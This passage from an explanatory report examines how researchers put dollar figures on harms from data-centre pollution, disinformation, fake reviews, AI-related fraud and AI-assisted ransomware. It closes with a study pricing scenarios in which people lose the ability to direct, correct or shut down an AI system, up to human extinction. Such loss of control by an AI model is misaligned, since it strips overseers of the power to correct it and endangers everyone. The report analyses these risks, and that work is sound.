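The studies agree less well on emissions. Guidi and colleagues give an average of 545 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, compared with 370 for the US grid and about 420 implied by Muller's figures. At 545 grams, Muller's estimate of greenhouse damage would be $26 billion. But the fuel mix Guidi and colleagues report, 15 per cent coal and 38 per cent gas, would produce only about 300 grams at the emission rates that Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid list. The 545 figure is therefore probably too high, which a reader can work out without redoing the rest of the study.

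Satellite measurements can show whether the pollution reaches the air. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the turbines that power SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre in Southaven, Mississippi. From April to July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometres was about 50% higher than in the two previous years, and the increase grew as more turbines arrived. The team's inventory put nitrogen oxide emissions at 216 kilograms an hour, within the range of 181 to 309 implied by records of gas deliveries later that summer.

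Muller's method also doesn't account for turbines like these, because it applies the grid's average emissions to every data centre, including any that generate their own power. The turbines without catalytic pollution controls emitted about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per MWh, more than twice the marginal rate of the regional grid.

Qiang and colleagues estimated that the fleet causes 4.4 deaths a year, valued at $49 million. When they assumed that the turbines released their emissions at ground level, their main model gave 5.4 deaths and Muller's AP4 gave 6.0. The results differed more on where people would die. About 97 per cent of the deaths were outside Mississippi in AP4, compared with 82 per cent in the main estimate. National totals are therefore probably more reliable than figures for a single state or county.

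The satellite data couldn't confirm the estimated deaths, half of which the main model placed more than about 150 kilometres away. When the team replaced the concentration-response function with one from a more recent study of US adults, the estimate rose from 4.4 deaths to 8.5. Muller's estimate of local damage more than doubled after a similar change, so β remains uncertain by a factor of about two even where the emissions are well known. Longer health studies could narrow that uncertainty, but they can't settle the discount rate behind the carbon price, because that rate depends partly on how much people today think they owe to later generations.

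## Disinformation totals, where cause is hardest to show

A false story costs people money only if some of them see it, change their minds because of it and then act differently. The calculation therefore needs more than a count of views:

**Loss = people who see the story × share who change their minds × share of those who act on it × loss per person who acts**

Suppose a million people see a false claim that a brand of pushchair is unsafe. If 5 per cent of them newly believe it and a tenth of those throw away a $100 pushchair, the loss is $500,000. Websites record how many people saw a page, but it is much harder to observe how many were persuaded and how many of those acted on it. Many people who share a false story already agreed with it, and people who change their minds often do nothing about it. According to CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence*,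 a British study that covers Russian campaigns, researchers have no agreed framework for measuring what such campaigns achieve. The most widely quoted totals leave out both the share of people persuaded and the share of those who act.

### CHEQ's $78 billion

Roberto Cavazos, the University of Baltimore economist whom CHEQ commissioned in 2019, reached $78 billion by adding seven items.

| Item | Amount | What the number measures |
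|---|---|---|
| Stock-market losses | $39 billion | 0.05 per cent of the value of the world's stock markets |
| Financial misinformation | $17 billion | US retirement savers' losses from misleading advice |
| Reputation management | $9.54 billion | Forecast size in 2022 of the market for social media management and analytics |
| Health misinformation | $9 billion | Yearly US cost of diseases in adults that vaccines can prevent |
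| Platform safety | $3 billion | Twitter's revenue in 2018 |
| Political spending | $0.4 billion | 2 per cent of election spending in nine countries |
| Brand safety | $0.25 billion | Advertising income of extremist and disinformation sites |
| **Total** | **$78.19 billion** | |

The addition is correct, but hardly any of the items measures a loss caused by false news. The $3 billion appears to come from a remark by Mark Zuckerberg that Facebook's safety budget was larger than Twitter's revenue. The $9.54 billion is a forecast for an entire software market. Reputation management is only one segment of that market, and companies also buy the tools to schedule posts and count followers. The retirement savers lost money to financial advisers, many of whom had conflicts of interest, and would have lost about as much without false stories online.

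The health item uses an attributable share of 1, which assumes that every unvaccinated adult skipped vaccines because of false information. Some adults skip vaccines because they are busy or uninsured, or because nobody reminded them. If false information accounted for a tenth of the cost, the item would be $0.9 billion.

For elections, Cavazos started from a study in which false articles made up 2.6 per cent of the hard news late in the 2016 US campaign. He rounded this down to 2 per cent and applied it to campaign budgets. But a share of articles doesn't measure a share of spending, because a false article can cost far less to produce than a truthful television advertisement.

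The $78 billion total is meant to be global, but $26 billion of it covers only the United States. Cavazos called his figures conservative. The true cost of false information could well be higher than his total, because he put no price on political violence or lost trust in institutions, but no one can judge from the seven items whether it is.

### How a price fall becomes a loss

Half of the total depends on the stock-market item, and its main example is a news report. On 1 December 2017, ABC News reported that Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser, would testify that Donald Trump had directed him to contact Russian officials during the 2016 campaign. Between 11:06 and 11:34 that morning, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 38 points, which CHEQ converted into a loss of $341 billion. By the end of the day, the loss had shrunk to $51 billion.

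Neither amount isolates the effect of the false report. Flynn pleaded guilty that day to lying to the FBI, as Krauskopf and Joyner reported for Reuters, so investors were also reacting to true news about the same investigation. Prices recovered after Senate Republicans said they had enough votes for a large tax cut. ABC corrected its story only after the market had closed, according to The Washington Times (2017), so most of the "loss" disappeared before the correction.

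The $51 billion appears to be the index's fall over the entire day. According to Fox Business' *Dow trims losses as investors digest Flynn news, eye tax reform progress*, the S&P 500 closed down 5.48 points, which is $49 billion at CHEQ's rate of about $9 billion a point. Shares were already slightly lower before ABC's report, so the report did not cause all of that fall.

A brief fall in prices also mostly moves money between investors. Someone who sold $10,000 of shares at the bottom received about $9,860, and the buyer gained most of the $140 difference when prices recovered. Investors who kept their shares lost nothing from the dip. If, for illustration, investors sold $20 billion of shares at an average of 1 per cent below their earlier price, they gave up $200 million, less than a thousandth of $341 billion. Holders of some other assets gained. Fox Business' *U.S. Stocks End Lower but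 Recover From Sharp Drop on Flynn News* described investors rushing into gold and government bonds, whose prices rose.

Some false stories do lasting damage. A bank may fail if a rumour frightens its depositors, and companies may have to pay more to raise money if investors stop trusting the news. A careful estimate would include those losses and exclude price falls that reverse within hours.

CHEQ's list of incidents also includes false stories that raised prices. Twitter's shares jumped more than 8 per cent after an invented takeover offer. Counting a temporary fall as a loss to society would mean counting a temporary rise as a gain, and neither is correct. Evidence on deliberate fakes points mostly to rises. *Fake News*, a study of financial markets, examined 171 articles that an undercover investigation had identified as paid-for and false, covering 47 companies. CHEQ itself cites Yale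 research finding that deceptive articles on investment sites temporarily raised share prices, particularly at small firms. The victims in such cases are people who bought at the inflated price, and their money went to the sellers.

The ABC report was arguably outside CHEQ's subject. MediaPost's commentary *Do Not Conflate Mistakes With Fake News* objects that the report was an honest error by journalists, whereas the definition of fake news that CHEQ quotes requires an intention to deceive.

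CHEQ's report states that "up to 0.05%" of market value is at risk, and multiplies $78 trillion by 0.0005 to get $39 billion. The figure doesn't follow from the ABC example or any other case on the list. Cavazos told Institutional Investor that the share came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. He called the result a lower bound, although "up to" describes an upper bound. The report doesn't include the inputs, such as how often false stories move markets, by how much and for how long, so readers can't tell which description is right. A share of 0.01 per cent would make this item $7.8 billion and the total $47 billion, while 0.1 per cent would make them $78 billion and $117 billion.

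### The $152 billion for fake reviews

Two years later, CHEQ and Cavazos published an estimate for fake online reviews. MediaPost's *Fake Online Reviews Becoming A $152 Billion Problem, CHEQ Finds* lists the inputs, and the headline number is simply their product:

**$4.28 trillion of online sales × 0.89 × 0.04 = $152 billion**

The 89 per cent is the share of consumers who check reviews before buying. CHEQ treated it as the share of *spending* that reviews influence, although a person who checks reviews for a camera may not check them for printer paper.

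The 4 per cent is the share of reviews that are fake. ChinaTravelNews gives rates of about 8 per cent for Yelp, 5.7 for Trustpilot, 0.6 for TripAdvisor and less than 1 for Amazon. The plain average of the four is just under 4, but it gives Yelp, which mostly carries reviews of local businesses, the same weight as Amazon, which makes about half of all US online sales. Using 1 per cent throughout would cut the estimate to $38 billion. The Yelp and Trustpilot rates also include reviews that those companies had removed, which can't mislead shoppers once they are gone. But platforms miss some fakes and have a reason to understate the problem, so the true share could be higher than 4 per cent.

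Even a correct estimate of the share of reviews that are fake wouldn't establish the share of purchases they affect. If 4 per cent of reviews are fake and a shopper reads 20, she has a 56 per cent chance of seeing at least one fake. A fake review might decide her purchase or make no difference among the others. CHEQ's multiplication in effect assumes that each purchase depends on a single review.

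The resulting $152 billion is an amount of spending, not a loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Online Reviews Linked to $152 Billion in Global Purchases* reported it that way. The World Economic Forum's *Fake online reviews cost $152 billion a year* (2021) describes it as spending that fake reviews influence, but also calls it a cost in the title and a "direct loss" further down. The article also puts influenced spending in the United States at $791 billion, more than five times the world total. That figure is all US online sales, of which CHEQ's formula counts $28 billion as influenced. *Five Star Fakes* (DePompa, 2022) reported that fake reviews had cost businesses and consumers $152 billion, and *What's the real cost of disinformation for corporations?* (Serrano, 2025) assigned the whole cost to businesses.

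Businesses as a group can't have lost that amount, because the sales that honest sellers missed went to other sellers. Economists have tried to measure directly what consumers lose by buying worse products.

Akesson and co-authors ran an experiment in which fake reviews led shoppers to choose lower-quality products. They estimated that shoppers lost about 12 cents for each dollar spent. Applying that rate to CHEQ's $152 billion would give a loss of $18 billion. The rate may not hold in real shopping, where people can return goods or look elsewhere for advice. Fake reviews also had less effect on participants who distrusted reviews and more on frequent online shoppers, and a short lesson in spotting fakes reduced the loss by 44 per cent.

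The UK government's *Fake online reviews research* estimated the annual harm to UK consumers at £50 million to £312 million. The consultancy Alma Economics produced the estimate by combining a model that classified reviews as genuine or fake with an experiment on what shoppers bought. Even the top of the range is less than a tenth of the $5 billion in UK spending that CHEQ estimated was influenced by fake reviews.

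These estimates can miss some effects on the wider market. In their Amazon study *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2024) point out that shoppers who distrust all ratings may pass over good products. An estimate made by multiplying completed sales can't include that loss. But mistrust can also benefit consumers, because it makes it harder for highly rated sellers to charge more.

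### Sopra Steria's $417 billion

The French technology company Sopra Steria (2026) estimated that disinformation had an economic impact of $417 billion in 2024: $393 billion in financial effects, $14 billion in political costs and $10 billion in social ones. The company says it combined existing studies, documented cases and economic modelling. Spending influenced by fake reviews accounts for $227 billion, or 54 per cent, of the total.

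CHEQ's two percentages would produce exactly this amount if online sales had reached $6.4 trillion, a plausible level for 2024. The stock-market item also fits CHEQ's method. BriefGlance's *Disinformation's Staggering $417 Billion Toll on the Global Economy* (2026) puts it at $60 billion, which is 0.05 per cent of $120 trillion, roughly the value of the world's stock markets in 2024. Either match could be a coincidence. But if Sopra Steria did update CHEQ's calculations, more than two-thirds of the new total has the same problems as CHEQ's, and neither total is independent evidence for the other.

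Sopra Steria's *The global economic impact of disinformation* gives a low scenario of $355.6 billion and a high one of $516.4 billion, but this range also leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is how much of the $227 billion of spending to count as a loss. Counting a loss of 12 cents per dollar spent, instead of the full amount, would reduce that item to $27 billion and the total to $217 billion, far below the low scenario.

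Part of the remainder is stolen money, including $5.5 billion from cryptocurrency scams in which criminals befriend their victims. VOVWORLD's *Fake news costs global economy 417 billion USD annually* also lists among the losses about $16 billion that social media companies earned from fraudulent content. Scammers pay for advertisements with money they steal, so adding that revenue to victims' losses would count some of the money twice. Sopra Steria's own announcement mentions $16.4 billion of such revenue at Meta only to show how profitable disinformation is, so the item may not be in the total. But the announcement describes the $417 billion both as an economic impact and as what the disinformation "industry was worth", and an industry's income is not a measure of the harm it does.

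BriefGlance reports that the company's scientific committee used the Shapley value, a formula for dividing a joint result among several causes, to guard against double counting. The formula adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each contributes. In the earlier example of 100 frauds costing $1,000 each, 20 needed only leaked data, 10 only a cloned voice and 60 both. Leaked data contributes $20,000 if added first and $80,000 if added last, for an average of $50,000. Cloned voices contribute $10,000 or $70,000, for an average of $40,000. The shares now add up to $90,000, the amount that removing both causes would have saved. The formula splits the 60 shared frauds equally by convention, and it can't turn a spending figure into a measure of loss or show that a false story changed anyone's behaviour.

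Sopra Steria also estimates that AI has increased the impact of disinformation by 15 to 20 per cent. If that applies to the whole total, AI accounts for $54–70 billion of it, five or six times the $11 billion that the company lists for deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud. Most of AI's supposed effect would then come from items such as fake reviews, where the loss itself is uncertain.

### False news and the business cycle

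Tiziana Assenza, a Toulouse economist on Sopra Steria's scientific committee, has tried to estimate an effect from data. In *From Buzz to Bust*, Assenza, Collard and colleagues (2024) asked whether the US economy did worse after bursts of false news. They used statements about technology that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had examined to measure unexpected changes in the amount of false news, then tracked the economy after each change. In an invented example, if unemployment would normally have been 5.0 per cent but averaged 5.1 per cent after such bursts, they would attribute the extra 0.1 percentage points to false news.

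Assenza and colleagues found that false news about technology raised economic uncertainty and unemployment, reduced production, and contributed substantially to the business cycle. Their approach avoids guessing how many people believed a story or what they did next, but it assumes that nothing else that affects the economy tends to happen when false claims increase.

That assumption may not hold. PolitiFact's staff choose which statements to check, and they may check more claims about technology when the subject is already in the news. A wave of layoffs at technology companies could prompt false rumours and also raise unemployment. The rumours would then look harmful even if everyone ignored them. Economists can adjust for what was already known about the economy, but they can't be sure they have removed every such link.

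The results also can't be converted into an annual cost. The study measures the effect of false news rising above its expected level, but in other months false news falls below that level. If the effects are symmetrical, production in those months is higher than expected, and the gains and losses roughly cancel over time. Estimating the cost of the *usual* amount of false news would require a comparison with an economy that had none, and the data include no such economy.

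### Vaccines and false beliefs

The harm from disinformation was easier to estimate for COVID-19, because health agencies recorded who was vaccinated and trials had measured what vaccination prevented. Researchers still had to estimate how many people refused a vaccine because of false information.

In October 2021, Richard Bruns and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security estimated that misinformation and disinformation about the vaccines cost the United States $50–300 million a day. They started from about $1 billion a day in harm from people's decisions not to be vaccinated, and assumed that false information caused between 5 and 30 per cent of those decisions:

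**$1 billion × 0.05 = $50 million, and $1 billion × 0.30 = $300 million**

The sixfold range reflects only uncertainty about the attributable share. The $1 billion is also uncertain and may be low. At $10 million a death, 100 deaths a day would reach that figure, and in September 2021 the disease was killing more than 1,500 Americans a day, most of them unvaccinated. Multiplying the range by 365 would give $18–110 billion a year, but that would assume a severe wave of infections lasted all year.

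The Council of Canadian Academies, which assembles expert panels to advise governments, took a more detailed approach in *Fault Lines* (2023). Its panel modelled how COVID-19 spread in Canada between March and November 2021 under two scenarios. One used actual vaccinations. In the other, about 2.3 million hesitant people who believed that COVID-19 was a hoax or an exaggeration were vaccinated as soon as they were eligible. The second scenario had about 200,000 fewer cases, 13,000 fewer hospital admissions and 2,800 fewer deaths, and hospital costs were about C$300 million lower.

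To attribute that whole difference to misinformation, the panel had to assume that false beliefs kept all 2.3 million people from being vaccinated on time. Some may have refused the vaccine because they already distrusted the government, then called the disease a hoax to justify their decision. Correcting that belief would not have changed the decision. If half would have refused anyway, the number of avoidable deaths would be nearer 1,400, though infections don't fall in exact proportion to vaccinations. The scenario could also understate the harm, because it left out people who accepted that the disease was real but believed false stories about the vaccine's side effects.

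The C$300 million covers only hospital care, though news reports often gave it as the cost of misinformation. It leaves out lost wages, lasting illness and any value for the 2,800 lives lost. At the $10 million per death that Muller used for air pollution, the deaths alone would come to US$28 billion, roughly a hundred times the hospital costs.

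## AI harm figures from complaints, forecasts and scenarios

Americans who lose money to internet crime can report it to an FBI complaint centre, which published its first count of AI-related losses in April 2026. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* puts these losses at $893 million, from 22,364 complaints. Losses from all internet crime in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, from just over a million complaints, so AI-related cases made up 2.2 per cent of complaints and 4.3 per cent of losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) presented the $893 million as money stolen in AI-enabled scams, but the FBI defines AI-related losses more loosely.

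### What the AI tag records

The FBI gives each complaint one crime type, such as extortion, and can add labels for the tools involved. The AI label applies when a complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". Analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the criminal used AI.

The label can therefore be wrong in both directions. Someone who invested in a fake fund that promised profits from an "AI trading robot" would mention AI in the complaint, even if the robot never existed and people ran the whole scam. Someone who paid a false invoice after a well-written email would probably not mention AI, because a good email looks the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. The FBI calls this crime business email compromise and warns that criminals can use chatbots to commit it, but only 135 of the 24,768 complaints about it mentioned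 AI. Those 135 complaints accounted for $30 million of the $3.0 billion in losses.

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71 per cent, of the AI-related losses. Total losses to investment fraud were $8.6 billion, and the FBI says the gap between the two figures shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. Many probably don't, but the gap would be the same if criminals had used no AI in the other cases. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* described the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, although the AI-related label shows only that the complaint mentioned AI.

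The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference seems to come from the mix of crimes rather than AI's effect on the amount stolen in each one. Investment fraud, which involves unusually large losses, makes up 19 per cent of AI-related complaints but only 7 per cent of all complaints. The average AI-related loss is 22 per cent above the category average for investment fraud, but about 24 per cent below it for romance scams and technical support scams.

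These comparisons leave out many cases. The FBI's tables of AI-related complaints by crime type total 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, so about 40 per cent of all AI-related complaints and 11 per cent of the losses have no listed type.

### Why a perfect tag would not be enough

Suppose investigators could establish exactly which criminals used AI. They would still have to subtract the losses that would have happened anyway.

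In a hypothetical set of 1,000 frauds that each cost $1,000, criminals used AI in 400, but 300 of those would have succeeded without it. Victims mentioned AI in 60 complaints. An estimate based on those complaints would be $60,000, and one that counted every fraud involving AI would be $400,000, while the loss caused by AI was $100,000. If only 20 of the frauds had depended on AI, it would have caused $20,000 of losses, and the complaint-based estimate would be three times that amount.

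SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the official count "a floor, not a ceiling". The count probably does understate losses from frauds that used AI, but it could exceed the losses that AI caused, because nobody knows how many of the frauds tagged as AI-related would have worked without it.

Complaints can show that a scam involved AI without showing how much of the loss AI caused. Cryptocurrency investment scams, the largest category, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI attributes most of them to organised gangs in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run the scams. Criminals can now use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once. If a gang replaced its workers with chatbots and stole the same amount, every case would involve AI, but none of the losses would be attributable to it. If the chatbots let the gang steal ten times as much by reaching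 more people, 90 per cent of the losses would be attributable to AI, though the complaints would read much the same.

### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure includes fraud committed without AI. It is close to the $12.5 billion that the FBI recorded for all internet crime that year, and the forecast uses the FBI's 26 crime types. The $40 billion is therefore a forecast of fraud in general when criminals have access to generative AI. Quoting it as the cost of AI fraud wrongly attributes the whole $12.3 billion baseline to AI, as well as the increase.

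Deloitte's staff gave each crime type a "generative AI fraud risk" score, then chose growth rates for each type up to 2027 under conservative, base and aggressive assumptions about how widely criminals would adopt AI. They say the inputs were historical trends and the views of Deloitte's fraud specialists. Their note on method doesn't include the scores or growth rates for individual types, so readers can't repeat the calculation.

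Small changes in those rates would change the forecast a lot, because growth compounds. If a type of crime costs $5 billion in 2023 and that cost grows by 50 per cent a year, it reaches $25.3 billion in 2027. At 40 per cent a year, it reaches $19.2 billion. One specialist's choice between these two plausible-sounding rates would change the national forecast by about $6 billion.

The announcement doesn't specify which scenario the $40 billion comes from. It is probably the aggressive one, because the announcement says "as much as" $40 billion further down and takes its $11.5 billion estimate for email fraud from that scenario. However, "$40 billion by 2027" sounds like a central forecast when quoted alone. The announcement also gives a growth rate of 32 per cent a year, which would produce only $37 billion, whereas reaching $40 billion would require 34 per cent.

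The forecast does not include a comparison projection of fraud without generative AI. The following table gives some possible ones, all starting from Deloitte's $12.3 billion.

| Yearly growth without AI | Losses in 2027 without AI | Part of the $40 billion due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12.3 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 10 per cent | $18.0 billion | $22.0 billion |
| 20 per cent | $25.5 billion | $14.5 billion |
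| 30 per cent | $35.1 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 57 per cent (the rate from 2020 to 2022) | $74.0 billion | −$34.0 billion |

The last row uses real data, though it isn't a serious prediction. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. Losses then grew more slowly, by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. The earlier rise shows that fraud can grow very fast without generative AI, so fast growth afterwards is poor evidence of AI's effect. The slowdown doesn't mean that AI reduced fraud, since the earlier years included a pandemic and a cryptocurrency boom.

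Losses have so far been fairly close to the forecast. Steady growth towards $40 billion in 2027 would have put them at $22.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. To reach $40 billion, losses would now have to grow by 38 per cent a year, compared with 26 per cent in 2025. If growth stays at 26 per cent, losses in 2027 will be about $33 billion.

Deloitte's forecast for email fraud, its main example and the only component it published, has been much less accurate than its forecast for the total. Email fraud cost $2.7 billion in 2022, and steady growth towards the forecast $11.5 billion in 2027 would have brought it to about $6.4 billion in 2025. The actual figure was $3.0 billion, which would have to nearly quadruple in two years to match the forecast. Losses from other crimes made up the difference in the total. Among people aged 60 and over, for example, investment fraud losses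 rose from $1.2 billion in 2023 to $3.5 billion in 2025. The total may therefore have come out roughly right for reasons other than the growth in email fraud that Deloitte expected.

Deloitte's $40 billion forecast covers all fraud, so it can't fairly be compared with the FBI's $893 million, which covers only complaints that mention AI. The FBI figure can be used to check the claim that AI fraud alone will cost $40 billion in 2027. Unless most AI fraud currently goes unrecognised, that claim would require losses to rise 45-fold in two years.

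### The same attacks with and without AI

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built the comparison that Deloitte left out. The team, led by the research organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. Each model has the same form:

**Yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack**

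The modelers estimate the four inputs twice, first for a world where attackers get no real help from AI and then for attackers with AI of a given ability. The difference is the harm AI adds. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, sets out the general procedure.

One of the models covers ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and concerns attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. Without AI, the team assumed 10 gangs of about 10 people, each making 200 attacks a year. An attack succeeds only if every step does. The team put the chance of collecting the victim's data at 90 per cent, of keeping contact with the planted software at 90 per cent and of doing the final damage at 80 per cent. Those three steps alone bring the chance of success down to 65 per cent, and the harder steps, such as breaking in, reduce it to 6.4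 per cent. Each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

**10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year**

About $165,000 of the damage per attack is ransom, assuming 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. The rest is the cost of recovery. Ransom is a transfer from victims to criminals, so subtracting the criminals' gains would give a baseline of about $83 million.

Unusually, Murray and colleagues checked whether these inputs imply plausible results. Each gang would take $2.1 million a year in ransoms, leaving perhaps $150,000 a person after costs, several times what a cybersecurity professional earns in Russia. They think roughly 3,000 people work in this business. If all of them earned similar amounts, ransoms would total about $600 million a year, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check can't confirm each input, because an overestimate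 of the number of gangs could offset an underestimate of the number of attacks, but it would have exposed a baseline that was wrong by a factor of 20.

Modest help from AI can greatly increase the total in such a model. If AI raised each input by a quarter, there would be 12.5 gangs, 250 attacks each, an 8 per cent chance of success and $1 million of damage per success. The total would be $250 million, and AI would be responsible for $148 million of it. These increases are invented, and the real ones are difficult to determine.

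### Asking experts what AI adds

No data link an AI system's test results to the number of ransomware gangs, so the team used expert elicitation, as Trasande's team did for hormone-disrupting chemicals. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each problem they looked at from two standard tests of hacking ability, the experts assumed that an AI system could solve that problem and all easier ones. They then estimated each input to the ransomware model, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They revised their answers after a discussion led by people with strong forecasting records.

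With ten inputs and five problems per test, each expert had to make 50 such judgements. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about the chance of success at each step. One gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Some of the tests were also only loosely related to the inputs. For example, the team used puzzles partly about cryptography to predict how AI would affect ransom negotiations, because no negotiation test was available.

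Human experts gave estimates only for the ransomware model. For the other models, the team asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. The team also used the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare the two methods. Their probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in harm that the human experts expected was in some cases more than ten times what the simulated experts expected, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

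In seven of the nine models, estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest rise for amateur phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the simulated experts' answers was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall seems to be an artefact of the method. The baseline ranges for these attacks were lopsided, with a small chance of very large values. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more even ranges, which cut off the large values and so lower the average even if AI makes no difference to the attackers.

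For ransomware against smaller companies, the simulated experts' estimates of annual harm with AI ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range, even after leaving out the most extreme 5 per cent at each end. The most likely value was $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline. AI could still add to the harm, because the distribution is so lopsided that its average is much higher than its most likely value.

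Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, for several reasons. Their assumptions that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own both raise the result. The simulated experts' caution probably lowers it, and the result is probably also too low now because AI systems have improved considerably since October 2025. A version that assumed AI could solve every problem in both tests gave a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion and may now be closer to reality.

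Experts can't express AI's contribution to an entirely new kind of attack as a percentage increase, because the baseline is zero. If amateurs never attack uranium plants today, for example, someone has to propose absolute numbers without historical data.

Despite these problems, the model is more useful to critics than Deloitte's $40 billion forecast, which has no inputs they can change. A critic who thinks there are 30 gangs can enter that number in the model and see the baseline estimate triple.

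### Prices for losing control of AI

Some researchers worry about events far larger than a wave of ransomware, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put dollar values on such scenarios. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 of them were concrete enough to price.

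They priced about half of the 12 by matching them to existing estimates for the same or a very similar event, and the rest with rough calculations of their own. Their sources include research on the Great Depression, the effects of Hurricane Maria on Puerto Rico and the medical costs of anxiety disorders. As a simple illustration, if an AI-caused slump cut world output of $110 trillion by 15 per cent for one year, the loss would be $16.5 trillion.

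The prices range from $30 billion to $550 trillion. The top value is for human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios, and roughly equals the world's total wealth. It is hard to interpret as a measure of what people would lose, because wealth is valuable because someone can use it, and extinction would leave nobody. Valuing 8 billion deaths at $10 million each, as Muller valued deaths from air pollution, would give $80,000 trillion, about 145 times as much. That isn't a sound price either, because humanity couldn't pay so much more than everything it owns. Neither method counts people who would otherwise have been born.

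Stix and colleagues needed the prices only to sort scenarios by scale. They scored each scenario from 0 to 100 on severity, meaning how many people the harm affects and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to stop. The scales are logarithmic, so $30 billion scores 71 and $550 trillion scores 100, although the second amount is more than 18,000 times the first. A tenfold error in a price therefore hardly matters for this sorting.

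The team used the same dollar estimate for both axes of the graph, so it contains less information than it appears to. A one-day blackout and a slow crisis lasting years would appear at the same point if they cost the same. The 12 scenarios are also not representative of the harms researchers fear. The team left out a gradual loss of human influence because it is so hard to price, whereas extinction, as they acknowledge, is easy to price once someone has chosen a value for everything.

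They attached no probabilities to any of the scenarios. They argue that society is very likely to face a threat of this kind eventually, but that claim can't be used in an annual total without an estimate of how likely the threat is in a given year.

### How one unlikely event can take over a total

Suppose ordinary AI harms, such as fraud and pollution, cost $10 billion a year, and an estimator adds the cost of a $550 trillion event multiplied by its chance of happening in a given year.

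| Chance in a given year | Expected yearly loss from the event | Total with ordinary harms | Event's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $550 billion | $560 billion | 98 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | $55 billion | $65 billion | 85 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5.5 billion | $15.5 billion | 35 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.55 billion | $10.55 billion | 5 per cent |

If the event's yearly probability exceeds 1 in 55,000, it adds more to the total than all the ordinary harms combined. No one could determine from data whether the true probability is above or below that threshold. The total would then depend more on one person's guess than on years of careful work on fraud and pollution.

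Leaving the event out would only replace that guess with zero. Governments already spend money on floods they expect once in several centuries, and expected losses are a reasonable way to decide how much to spend. But engineers have records of river levels for floods, and the damage is limited to one valley.

It is better to report the two parts separately. The people in this example would lose $10 billion in nearly every year and everything in one year, so the $65 billion total would not match the loss in any year. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds some amount, such as a 1 per cent chance of losing more than $50 billion. This would also help with less extreme attacks, because a few very damaging ones may account for much of the expected loss, and experts find it hard to allow for them when estimating an average.

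### Why incident counts don't convert to dollars

AI incident databases look like a more solid starting point because they record events that have happened. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose contributors collect news reports and combine those about the same event into one entry. The TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Incidents of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022.

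The number of entries in the database depends on what journalists cover and what contributors submit. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the rise reflects closer media attention to AI, and that all the reporting worldwide is a fraction of what people experience. Nobody knows how large that fraction is, so there is almost no basis for choosing a multiplier to correct for under-reporting. At an average loss of $50,000 per incident, 1,000 recorded incidents would imply a total loss of $5 billion if the press covers one incident in 100, and $500 billion if it covers one in 10,000.

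An estimator who assumed that unreported losses were as large as those in news stories would get a total that was far too high, even if the share of losses reported were known, because newspapers prefer spectacular cases. Deloitte opens its forecast with a Hong Kong employee who sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of her colleagues. That is more than 600 times the average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints.

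The entries also differ in how much harm they cover. One might describe a single scam call, while another might cover an image generator used on thousands of people. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early January 2026. Counting that as one incident is clearly too low, but if each image were counted separately, they would far outnumber everything else in the database. Most of the harm is distress and humiliation, and news reports give no dollar figure for it.

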